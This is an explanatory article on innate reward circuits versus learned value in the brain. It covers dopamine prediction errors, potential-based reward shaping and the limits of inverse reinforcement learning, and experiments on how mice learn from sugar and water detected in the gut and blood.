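# Innate reward circuits and learned value in the brain

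## What do reward and value mean when applied to a brain?

The brain's reward system is the set of circuits through which food, water, warmth, sex and many less obvious things influence what an animal does. Some of these circuits evolved to respond to particular conditions, such as nutrients in the gut or damage to the skin, without any learning. Other circuits learn which sounds, places and actions tend to precede important events. Neuroscientists describe this division with two terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from the consequences of their actions. *Reward* is the immediate signal that trains a learning system. *Value* is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a situation or an action.

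The distinction between reward and value is clear in a computer program, where a programmer writes down the rewards and the program works out the values. Nobody wrote down the rewards for a rat or a person, but the brain may still contain a specification of success that exists before any learning and guides the learning that follows. Whether it does is a question for both neuroscience and philosophy of mind.

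Suppose a rat hears a short sound at irregular moments, and a food pellet drops into a tray just after each sound. At first the rat ignores the sound and eats the pellet. After enough pairings, it heads for the tray as soon as it hears the sound. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation, outcome or bodily change. Here it assigns 1 to a pellet and 0 to everything else, including the sound. The rat's value for the sound starts at 0 and rises towards 1, while the reward function stays the same. If the rat will now press a lever just to hear the sound, the sound has also become a *conditioned reinforcer*, an initially neutral event that an animal works for after experiencing it together with a reward.

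On this description, the pellet is a *primary reward*, an event that acts as a reward without any earlier pairing with another reward. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, treat food, drink and sex as innately valuable, and money as valuable by association. The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, also calls food and drink primary, but he means that they serve survival and reproduction, and he adds that animals typically have to learn which things are food. If a primary reward must need no earlier pairing, then the look of a pellet and perhaps its flavour may be conditioned reinforcers, and the primary reward may be the pellet's effect on the gut or the blood. Schultz also points out that the body has no dedicated receptors for reward like the eye's receptors for light. He considers the nearest equivalent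 to be the sensors in the gut, liver and brain that detect glucose, fatty acids and the filling of the intestine, but he holds that these register only physical facts and that the brain's own activity determines the value of what they detect.

### Three trials of learning

The standard account of how the sound gains its value is the temporal-difference rule, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. It starts from a consistency condition: the reward to expect from now on should equal whatever arrives in the next step plus the reward to expect after that. When the two sides differ, the estimate was off, and the difference is the *reward prediction error*:

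error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives on this step, V(now) is the value of the situation the animal is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning moves V(now) by a fraction of the error:

V(now) becomes V(now) + α × error

where α, the learning rate, is also between 0 and 1. The rule's attraction is practical. An animal that waited for all its future food before checking a prediction would have to remember, all that while, which of its expectations to correct. This error is available one step later.

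Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. Each trial has two steps, from quiet to the sound and from the sound to the pellet, and no further reward follows. Because the sound comes at irregular times, the quiet before it doesn't predict when it will come, so the value of the quiet can stay at 0.

On the first trial the sound has no value yet, so its arrival produces an error of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. The pellet then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the sound's value by half that amount, to 0.5. On the second trial the sound's arrival therefore produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the pellet's error falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The third trial continues the same way.

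| Trial | V(sound) before | Error at the sound | Error at the pellet | V(sound) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On each trial where the pellet drops, the two errors add up to 1, and learning shifts more of that total from the pellet to the sound. If the pellet fails to drop on a fourth trial, the sound still produces an error of 0.875, and the error when the pellet was due is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

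### The same pattern in monkey neurons

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain, mostly in two neighbouring clusters, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Diederen and Fletcher estimate that a human brain has only about 400,000 of them, but their fibres spread widely. Many run to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions, and to the nucleus accumbens in its lower portion. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, also contain neurons that respond to reward. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors bodily needs and drives innate behaviour such as feeding and drinking. Schultz distinguishes the hypothalamus, which corrects a shortage of food or water once it has arisen, from the reward centres, which let an animal learn to act before the shortage comes.

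In the 1990s, recordings from dopamine neurons matched the arithmetic in the table. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the temporal-difference rule with the activity of single cells in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired their burst after the light instead of after the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its resting rate at the time the juice should have come, more than a second after the light, even though nothing in the surroundings marked that moment.

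These responses were similar from cell to cell and did not differ between juice and a piece of apple. They appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons. Air puffs to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth did not trigger them, but novel stimuli did for the first few presentations.

Schultz and colleagues also simulated the rule with two cues early in the trial and a reward 40 steps after the later one. During training, the error moved back to the earlier cue. To get the timing right, they gave each cue a separate adjustable weight for every moment after its onset, but they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain keeps such a record. The rule also fits the timing of real neurons' responses only loosely. When juice came half a second early, the neurons responded to it, as the rule predicts, but their firing did not dip at the usual time of the juice, as the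 simplest form of the rule implies it should.

Even so, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) ranks the core finding among the most replicated in neuroscience. The paper adds that the pattern is clearest in the neurons that run from the VTA to the nucleus accumbens, and that many dopamine neurons with other destinations do not show it.

### Supplying the error by hand

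A recording can show that a signal looks like an error, but not that the brain uses it as one. Researchers tested for that use with an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound, so that both cues come before the same food. When the sound later comes on alone, the rat behaves as if the sound predicted nothing, even though food had repeatedly followed it. The temporal-difference rule gives this result if it adds the predictions of all the cues present. The light already predicts the full unit of reward, so the error at the food is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the sound's value does not change. Schultz reported in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* that dopamine neurons fit this account. They do not respond when reward is left out after a blocked cue, but they fire a burst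 when it is delivered.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, supplied the missing prediction error artificially. During the stage with the added cue, they activated dopamine neurons in the VTA of rats just as the expected reward arrived. They did this with optogenetics, which uses light from an implanted fibre to make genetically modified neurons fire. The rats now learned about the added cue. In the example, an artificial error of 1 raises the value of the sound by half a unit on the first pairing, although the food is unchanged and the rat fully expects it.

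Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, describe a similar experiment in monkeys. Choosing either of two pictures brought the same juice, but one picture also brought optical stimulation of dopamine neurons, and the monkeys came to choose that one more often. When the optical fibre was in the other hemisphere, where the neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, the monkeys chose the two pictures about equally.

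A burst of dopamine at the right moment is enough to cause learning, but it is less certain what the animal learns. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) stimulated dopamine neurons in rats while the animals were learning which events go together, in some cases with no reward at all. The cues became linked to whatever came next, but did not become valuable themselves. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. These results are consistent with dopamine acting as a teaching signal, but count against the claim that the signal concerns reward alone. Some researchers go further and doubt that the brain stores values at all.

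### Why the error is neither reward nor value

Dopamine matches the error in this example, so calling it the brain's reward signal, as people often do, is wrong if reward means r. When a fully predicted pellet drops, the reward is 1 and the error is 0. When the sound comes on, the reward is 0 and the error is close to 1. The error also differs from value. After learning, the value of the sound stays high while the rat waits for food, but the error occurs only briefly, when the sound starts.

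At the sound itself, though, the prediction and the error are easy to confuse, because the dopamine burst there is about as large as the value the sound has acquired. Maes, Schoenbaum and Iordanova (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference*, separated them by suppressing dopamine activity in rats at the start of a cue that already predicted reward. If the burst at the cue were the prediction of food, suppressing it should make the food surprising again, and blocking should fail. If the burst is an error, suppressing it should leave the prediction intact but stop the animal from learning about whatever came before the cue. Blocking still occurred, but the rats did not learn about the earlier event, a form of learning psychologists call second-order conditioning, so the burst was working as an error.

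Schultz and colleagues listed what a nervous system would need in order to compute a prediction error and use it: access to the reward r, a signal for how the prediction has just changed, a place where the two are added, and a route from there back to the circuits that make the predictions. They proposed that the two signals are added in the ventral tegmental area (VTA). Their diagram shows reward information converging on the VTA but doesn't specify where that information comes from.

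Dopamine recordings cannot easily fill that gap, because they measure a sum, and different inputs can produce the same sum. A burst of a given size could come from an unpredicted pellet or from a sound that predicts a pellet, and the receiving circuits get the same signal either way. The stimulation experiments do not help here, since they inject the sum directly and bypass r. The sum also does not show what kind of reward was involved. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal relying on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, and they inferred that other structures must keep track of what the reward was. Finding out whether the brain represents r separately requires looking upstream of the dopamine neurons.

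### Three questions

The temporal-difference rule takes the reward r as given. When the rule is applied to a brain, three questions remain open, and answering one does not answer the others.

The formula has separate symbols for reward, r, and learned value, V, but the brain may not have a separate source for each. A single population of neurons might produce both, or r might turn out to be the value of whatever the animal learned about earliest in life. If innate reward does have its own source, some circuit generates reward in an animal that has learned nothing yet, and an experimenter should be able to damage or activate that circuit without changing learned values.

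A pellet is not very rewarding to a rat that has just eaten, so the one-line reward function cannot be right as it stands. But a rule that assigns 1 to a pellet when the rat is hungry and 0.1 when it is sated is still fixed. It just takes hunger as an extra input. The rule would not be fixed if experience could change it, so that something that at first only predicted food became rewarding in itself and stayed rewarding after the food stopped.

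A *specified objective* is a criterion of success fixed before learning begins, rather than acquired through it. A separate, fixed source of reward would be an obvious candidate. But a circuit that fires whenever sugar reaches the gut might merely cause learning, as sunlight causes growth, without setting a standard that the animal could meet or miss. What more the circuit would need depends on the theory of objectives one accepts. A specified objective is also distinct from the rat's *optimization target*, which is what the rat represents and tries to bring about. That target may be the pellet in the tray rather than the signal that trained the rat to go there.

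## Can behaviour alone show that reward and learned value are separate?

To look for a separate source of reward without intervening in the brain, an experimenter could record a rat's choices, calculate which rewards would make those choices the best available, and check whether these rewards stay the same while the rat learns. However, the calculation has many answers. Food could be the only reward, with the rat learning the value of everything else, or the reward function could already contain everything the rat appears to have learned. Both answers can fit the same choices, and sometimes even the same learning curve.

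### Many rewards fit the same choices

Computer scientists call this calculation inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that best obtains given rewards. The inverse problem is to infer the rewards from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. One intended use was to find out what a natural system optimises. The main difficulty was that so many reward functions qualify.

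Some of the ways that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour are trivial. If every event brings the same reward, no choice is better than any other, so any behaviour is optimal. Multiplying all rewards by ten also leaves the optimal choices unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes these cases from a more interesting one, in which two substantively different reward functions both explain the behaviour because the animal never faced a situation where they would lead to different choices.

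Suppose a rat must choose between two arms of a maze, with food worth 1 in the left arm and food worth 0.5 in the right. A rat that always chose the better food would turn left every time, and would do the same if the food on the right were worth 0.99 or nothing. Real rats are less consistent. If they choose the better food more often when the difference in value is larger, an observer who knows how noisy their choices are can infer that difference from the proportion of left turns.

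Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an observer could learn about an agent's rewards from unlimited data on its behaviour. If the agent is perfectly optimal, the observer cannot detect any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions optimal. Under two standard models of noisy choice, the observer can narrow down the rewards much further, but not completely. For example, if a maze arm holds a sweet pellet half the time and a salty one the other half, the rat's choices reveal only the average reward of the two. More importantly here, the observer also cannot detect a change called potential shaping, which can hide the whole difference between reward and learned value.

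### The shaping theorem

Potential shaping began as a way to give learning programs hints. When a goal is far away, a programmer may want to add small rewards along the route, but carelessly chosen rewards can teach the program the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example from the late 1990s in which two researchers rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point.

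Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The programmer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward for each step to

shaped reward = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The theorem is that the same policies are best under r and under the shaped reward.

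This is because nearly all the extra terms along a route cancel. The agent gains γΦ(next) when it enters a situation and loses Φ of that situation when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting multiplies it by γ, and the two cancel exactly. Only −Φ(start) is left. Every route from the same starting point loses this amount, so the ranking of the routes does not change, and a bicycle gains nothing from the extra terms by circling back to where it began.

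The theorem has several conditions:

- Φ depends only on the situation, and the situation includes everything that affects what can happen next.
- The γ in the added terms is the agent's own discount factor.
- Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends. If the right arm of the maze led to an exit with a potential of 1, the exit alone would add 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the total for going right, and the rat would prefer the worse food.
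- If γ is 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state with no further rewards.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

The theorem requires an animal's discounting to follow a single γ, which it may not do. The observer would still face ambiguity in that case, because *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that modified versions of shaping exist for agents that discount in other ways.

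### Moving learned value into the reward

The potential can be any function of the situation, including the value that a fully trained rat would have learned. Let γ be 0.9. Eating ends the trial, so the left arm has a value of 1 and the right arm 0.5. The best choice at the junction is to go left, so the junction has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Setting Φ equal to these values gives the following rewards.

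| Step | Reward from food alone | Calculation | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 | −0.45 |
| Eat in the left arm | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Eat in the right arm | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 | 0 |

The two reward functions are very different, but both make turning left worth 0.45 more than turning right. Under the original function, the rat finds both foods rewarding and doesn't care which way it turns for its own sake, so left is worth 0.9 and right 0.45. Under the shaped function, neither food is rewarding and turning right is itself a punishment, so left is worth 0 and right −0.45. Even a rat with noisy choices would turn left equally often under either function.

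Klassen points out that shaping lowers the value of each situation by exactly Φ. When Φ is the optimal value, the best attainable value becomes 0 everywhere, and the agent no longer needs to look ahead because the reward already accounts for future consequences. If Φ were half the optimal value, the other half would remain in V. The rat's choices depend on r and V together, and an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell how much each contributes.

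The shaped reward in the table, r + γV(next) − V(now), has the same formula as the reward prediction error. The same numbers could therefore be errors in one theory and rewards in another. But an error changes as V changes, whereas the potential in a shaped reward is fixed in advance.

This also limits what dopamine recordings can add. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose working backwards from recorded prediction errors to the brain's rewards. They warn that dopamine signals vary between cells, depend on the animal's internal state and drift over time. There is an algebraic problem as well. Rearranging the formula gives

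r = error + V(now) − γV(next)

so the observer needs V to find r. Suppose the dopamine neurons dip by 0.45 when the rat turns right and do nothing at the other three steps. If V is 0 everywhere, then turning right is punishing and food is not rewarding. If V is 0.9 at the junction and 1 and 0.5 in the arms, the same recording gives back the two foods. Any other choice of V yields yet another candidate, and all the candidates differ from one another by potential shaping, which is the ambiguity the recording was supposed to remove.

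Watching the animal learn may not help either. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with Φ added to its value estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections. Suppose both turn right on their first trial. The learner with shaped rewards starts with values of 0, so its error is −0.45 + 0 − 0 = −0.45. The other starts with the values from the maze, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45. The learners will also keep choosing with the same probabilities as long as their choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions, as in most common choice rules.

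A newborn animal may approach a smell because it has an inborn reward for doing so, or because it has an inborn expectation that the smell leads to something good. Both can produce the same behaviour from the first day onwards, so showing that a preference is innate does not show that it is part of the reward function.

### What happens when the foods change places

The experimenter now swaps the foods, so that the left arm holds the food worth 0.5 and the right arm the food worth 1. An agent that learns from the food itself gets less than it expected on the left, an error of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, two meals on the left lower that arm's value from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.625. One meal on the right raises that arm's value from 0.5 to 0.75, and the agent soon starts choosing the right arm at the junction. To find the better food, it has to try the right arm occasionally.

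By contrast, an agent whose reward function consists of the four frozen numbers in the table keeps turning left however long it trains. It still gets 0 for turning left and −0.45 for turning right, and neither food gives it any reward, so turning left is the right choice under its own reward function.

Swapping the foods exposes only frozen shaped rewards. Suppose the potentials stay as they were, and so are wrong for both arms, but the formula uses each food's new worth. Eating on the left then gives a reward of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and eating on the right gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

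| Source of reward after the swap | Total for left | Total for right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food itself | 0.45 | 0.9 | Right |
| The frozen numbers | 0 | −0.45 | Left |
| The shaping formula with the old potentials | −0.45 | 0 | Right |

So if a rat switches sides, its reward function responds to the food, but that function could still include any amount of potential.

Engineers run into the frozen case too. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how a reward inferred from behaviour in one environment can depend on features of that environment and stop producing the best behaviour when the environment changes.

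In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, for a certain type of noisy chooser, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. This is compatible with the last row of the table because the two results rest on different assumptions about what a reward can depend on. Cao and colleagues attach rewards to a situation and an action, regardless of where the action leads. A shaped reward then has the old layout built into it, so a new layout can expose it. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on where the agent ends up. The shaping term then adjusts to every layout, so rearranging the maze cannot reveal it. Changing the discount factor would, but nobody knows how to set a rat's discount factor to a chosen value.

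### Interventions that can separate reward from value

Swapping, removing or replacing the outcome rules out reward functions tied to particular places and movements. But to separate reward from learned value, an experimenter has to change something that affects the two differently.

Changing an animal's bodily needs could help separate reward from learned value. If a rat has just eaten its fill of the food in the left arm of a maze, that food should bring little reward, even though the maze hasn't changed. A rat guided only by a stored value should still turn left on its next run and change its choice only after eating there. If it turns right immediately, something other than that stored value has taken its new condition into account. However, a rat that has often been both hungry and full may have stored a separate value for each condition. A need the animal has never felt before is therefore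 a better test, as in experiments on rats deprived of salt for the first time.

Recording from the inputs to dopamine neurons could show the terms of the sum before the brain combines them. An input that carries r should respond equally strongly to a pellet whether or not the rat expects it, but not to a sound that predicts the pellet. An input that carries V should start responding to the sound as the rat learns. If single inputs showed a mix of these responses, that would be evidence against separate sources, at least at that stage of the circuit.

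Experimenters can also switch neurons on and off. Mineault and colleagues list electrical stimulation, optogenetics and heat-based methods as ways to establish that particular neurons cause a behaviour. Stimulating dopamine neurons supplies only the combined error, so experimenters should target the neurons upstream of them to separate reward from learned value.

At that stage, the temporal-difference rule gives different predictions for extra reward and extra value. If stimulation in the original maze adds 0.6 to the reward each time the rat eats on the right, the right arm comes to be worth 1.1, the total for going right rises to 0.99, and the rat prefers that side for as long as the stimulation continues. If stimulation instead adds 0.6 to the rat's estimate of value whenever it is in the right arm, the arm again seems to be worth 1.1 at first, and the rat may well choose it. But when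 the food arrives, the error is 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6. Learning lowers the rest of the estimate until the total is back at 0.5, and the rat returns to the left. The added value acts as a potential, which the rat gains on entering the arm and loses on leaving it.

Silencing neurons gives a similar contrast. If the experimenter silences the source of reward in a trained rat, the rat should still turn left on the first run, because its stored values are intact. The food then produces an error of 0 − 1 = −1, and the preference fades over the following runs. Silencing the neurons that store the values should remove the preference on the first run, while food should still be rewarding. If a single population did both jobs, silencing it would remove the preference and the food's rewarding effect together. In a real brain, silencing might also dull the rat's sense of taste or slow its movements, so the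 experimenter would have to check that the rat can still detect and reach the food.

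## Which signals reward an animal without being learned?

Food and water suit this kind of experiment because researchers can bypass the mouth when delivering them. A thirsty mouse tastes water as soon as it drinks, but the water takes minutes to leave the gut and dilute the blood. At each stage, the signal that reaches the brain could be an innate reward or a prediction of the next stage. A mouse should learn from an innate reward even if it has never experienced the next stage, and should keep learning from it even if the next stage never follows. A learned prediction works only after the mouse has experienced the next stage, and it fades when that stage stops following. An inborn expectation would work from the start but fade in the same way.

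### Sugar without the taste

De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) took sweetness out of the comparison by using mice without TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to signal sweetness (*Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*). According to Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*, these mice at first had no preference between sugar water and plain water, but they came to drink more of the sugar water after getting the two on alternate days for six days. When the researchers repeated the training with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the mice without TRPM5 did not.

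A follow-up study, *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling* (Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues, 2012), used bottle position as the cue. The researchers found which side of the cage each sweet-blind mouse preferred when both bottles held water, then always put the sucrose on the other side. After training, the mice drank more sucrose than before and the same amount of water. The effect varied between animals, with five of seven mice taking more than half their licks from the sucrose bottle.

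*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a similar experiment comparing sucrose with sucralose. Two groups of sweet-blind mice ended with preferences of 70 and 79 per cent for the sucrose side. Sweet-blind mice that also lacked one type of hypothalamic neuron stayed at 50 per cent, although only one of the two comparisons with the other groups was statistically significant.

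Sucrose, but not sucralose, also raised dopamine in the ventral striatum of the sweet-blind mice, and Oliveira-Maia and colleagues note that this happened without any conditioning. In normal mice, sucrose raised dopamine no more than sucralose did. Scientific American interprets this to mean that calories add no reinforcing power to the taste, but normal mice may have learned to expect calories from sweet food. Because dopamine tracks prediction errors, expected calories would not raise it further. Dopamine should then dip when sucralose brings no calories, but the researchers used microdialysis, which collects brain fluid over minutes and can miss a brief dip. The mice were also short of food and water throughout, so the results may not hold for animals that have just eaten.

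### What the gut detects

The sweet-blind mice could have been responding to energy or to sugar itself. The review *Learning of food preferences* describes experiments by Tan and colleagues (2020) that support the second explanation. Normal mice had 48 hours with two bottles, one of glucose and one of acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener. At first they drank similar amounts of each, but by the end they strongly preferred glucose. The same happened when the researchers replaced glucose with MDG, a modified sugar that the gut absorbs but the body cannot burn.

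Glucose and MDG in the intestine also activated a group of neurons in the brainstem region that receives gut signals through the vagus nerve. Acesulfame K did not activate them, and cutting the vagus in the neck abolished the response. Another review, *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, adds that mice did not develop the preference for sugar if researchers silenced either these neurons or the vagal fibres that supply them.

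The sensor is SGLT1, a protein in the gut wall that transports glucose. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that in mice bred without SGLT1, sugar in the intestine no longer activated any vagal neurons, while fat, which has its own sensors, still did. A reward function for the sugar circuit would therefore assign reward to whatever activates SGLT1, which is only a rough stand-in for energy. MDG activates it without providing energy, and fructose does not activate it despite having about as many calories as glucose.

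Some of the cells that detect sugar in the gut wall, called neuropod cells, signal to the vagus nerve using the transmitter glutamate. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* reports that activating these cells with light made mice drink more sucralose, unless the mice had first received drugs that block glutamate receptors. Silencing the cells blocked a preference for sucrose over sucralose that mice had already learned. If the cells only helped mice learn the preference, it should have survived at first. Signals from the gut arrive while a mouse is still drinking, so they may also influence the drinking directly.

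The role of the vagus is less settled than that of SGLT1. *Learning of food preferences* lists several older studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the vagus had been cut below the diaphragm. However, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026), in *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, found large effects from the same cut in mice. When they infused a mixture of fat and sugar into the stomach, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose immediately in mice with an intact vagus but did not change in mice with a cut one. An equal volume of water had no effect in either group. The mice with a cut vagus pressed a lever normally when each press earned a pellet, but pressed less when a pellet required five presses.

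The same mice also failed to develop a preference for a place where they had used a running wheel, or for one where they had received cocaine, which would be unexpected if the vagus carried only food reward. Onimus and colleagues found that the dopamine neurons of these mice fired more slowly and in fewer bursts even without any reward, so the vagus may set how responsive the dopamine system is to rewards of many kinds. They caution that the operation is permanent, removes many types of nerve fibre together and may cause the gut to adapt. The mice had at least three weeks to recover, which leaves time for such adaptation.

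### Water in the blood

The delay between drinking and its benefit is long enough for researchers to study the two separately. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) recorded from single dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice that had gone without water overnight. The mice drank freely for five minutes before the researchers removed the bottle. As the mice drank, 22 per cent of the neurons fired in time with the licking. About ten minutes after the first lick, when there was no longer any water in the cage, a second wave of activity began in 39 per cent of the neurons.

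This second wave depended on rehydration. When mice drank salty water that would leave them more dehydrated, the early response appeared but the late one did not. Water infused straight into the stomach produced the late response without any drinking. This response began about 14 minutes after the infusion started and lasted another 30 minutes, far longer than the bursts Schultz recorded in monkeys.

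The researchers then changed the blood more directly by injecting water or concentrated salt solution into the abdomen. Water activated many of the neurons and salt inhibited them, and these responses tracked the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. Mannitol, a sugar alcohol, inhibited the neurons about as much as salt at the same concentration, so the response was not specific to sodium. Drugs that lowered blood volume or blood pressure had much smaller effects. Salt given directly into a vein acted within seconds, which suggests that most of the usual delay is the time water takes to reach the blood.

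The signal reaches the VTA through the lateral hypothalamus. Neurons there that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA became active after an infusion of water. They inhibit other GABA neurons in the VTA that otherwise suppress the dopamine neurons, so the dopamine neurons can fire. When Grove and colleagues silenced the hypothalamic neurons before infusing water, the late dopamine response disappeared.

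Thirst changes how strongly dopamine neurons respond to water. The subfornical organ, a small brain structure that senses dehydration, contains neurons that drive drinking. Activating these neurons made sated mice drink voraciously, but it had little effect on dopamine neurons until the mice got water, when it increased the dopamine response. Thirst therefore seems to act more like a multiplier than like a reward or punishment itself, and a lack of sodium may change how rewarding salt is in a similar way.

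### Learning from water that has already gone

To find out whether mice learn from the late signal, Grove and colleagues separated a drink's flavour from its effect on the body. They gave thirsty mice one flavoured drink for three daily sessions and another for the next three. Each lick of one drink also triggered the infusion of a microlitre of water into the stomach, while each lick of the other triggered an infusion of the same volume of concentrated salt solution. Some mice had grape with water and lime with salt, and others had the reverse, so an existing preference for one flavour could not explain the result. In a final test with both bottles and no infusions, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had been paired with water. The dopamine release triggered by licking also changed over the training, as expected if the mice had learned to predict a drink's effects from its taste.

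Silencing the VTA dopamine neurons throughout training prevented the preference, possibly because the mice needed the dopamine response to the taste. In a second version, the researchers removed each drink after ten minutes and silenced the neurons only from then until the end of the hour. Control mice still learned, but the silenced mice did not, so the learning must have depended on dopamine activity after the drink was gone. The experiment does not show how much of the preference came from the benefit of water and how much from the harm of salt, because the training always contrasted the two.

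The result is hard to explain with the simplest temporal-difference rule. That rule changes the value of the situation the animal has just left, and ten minutes after a drink that situation is an empty cage. Value can pass back along a chain of situations, but only by one step per trial, and the mice had three sessions with each flavour. The alternative is that the flavour leaves a lasting trace. If the trace halved every minute, about a thousandth of it would remain after ten minutes, so it would have to fade more slowly.

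The experiment also does not establish that the late signal is pure reward. Repeating the recordings in the hypothalamus after the mice had learned the flavours would test this, since a pure reward signal should not shrink when a flavour predicts the water.

### A separate signal for nutrients

Grove and colleagues found that water and food activated partly different dopamine neurons. When they infused a liquid food into the stomach, 10 per cent of the neurons became active during the infusion and 13 per cent afterwards. How strongly a neuron responded to water did not predict how strongly it responded to food. They also measured dopamine release at seven brain sites, including the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in learning about food.

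| Where the water or food is | Main dopamine release for water | Main dopamine release for liquid food |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth | Many regions, including the nucleus accumbens | Many regions, including the nucleus accumbens |
| Gut | Several regions, but not the nucleus accumbens | Basolateral amygdala |
| Blood | VTA itself, and the dorsal striatum | Basolateral amygdala |

One group found that food in the gut raised dopamine only slightly in one part of the nucleus accumbens, but Onimus and colleagues recorded a clear rise there. The two groups used different foods, and the disagreement is unresolved.

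In a later preprint, *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues applied the same training method to sugar. Each lick of one flavour triggered an infusion of glucose, and each lick of the other an infusion of water. In control mice, preference for the glucose flavour rose from 35 to 81 per cent in six days. In mice whose VTA dopamine neurons the researchers silenced during training, it went from 48 to 53 per cent, not a reliable change. The silenced mice ate normal amounts of foods they already knew. They also learned as well as other mice to avoid a flavour that came before an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The dopamine neurons were therefore necessary for learning that a food is nourishing, but not that it makes the animal ill.

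Dopamine in the basolateral amygdala began to rise about 48 seconds after infused food entered the stomach, and stayed high for nine minutes after the infusion ended. Glucose raised the signal by 13.5 per cent, while water left it unchanged. The response was strongest towards the front of this region and, in both mice and humans, on the left side of the brain. The response to sugar depended on the gut sensor SGLT1, and the response to fat depended on other gut sensors.

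Grove, Hakimi and colleagues then used light to stimulate dopamine fibres instead of giving the mice nutrients. Mice drank two calorie-free flavours, and 20 seconds after they drank one of them, the researchers stimulated fibres in the front of the basolateral amygdala. The mice came to prefer that flavour. Stimulating dopamine fibres in four other regions, including the nucleus accumbens, did not produce a preference. Activity in one small pathway was thus enough to produce a preference, as sugar in the gut does. Unlike the hydration signal, nutrients had to overlap with the flavour in time. In pilot experiments, mice did not learn from an infusion that came later.

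### Are tastes only stand-ins?

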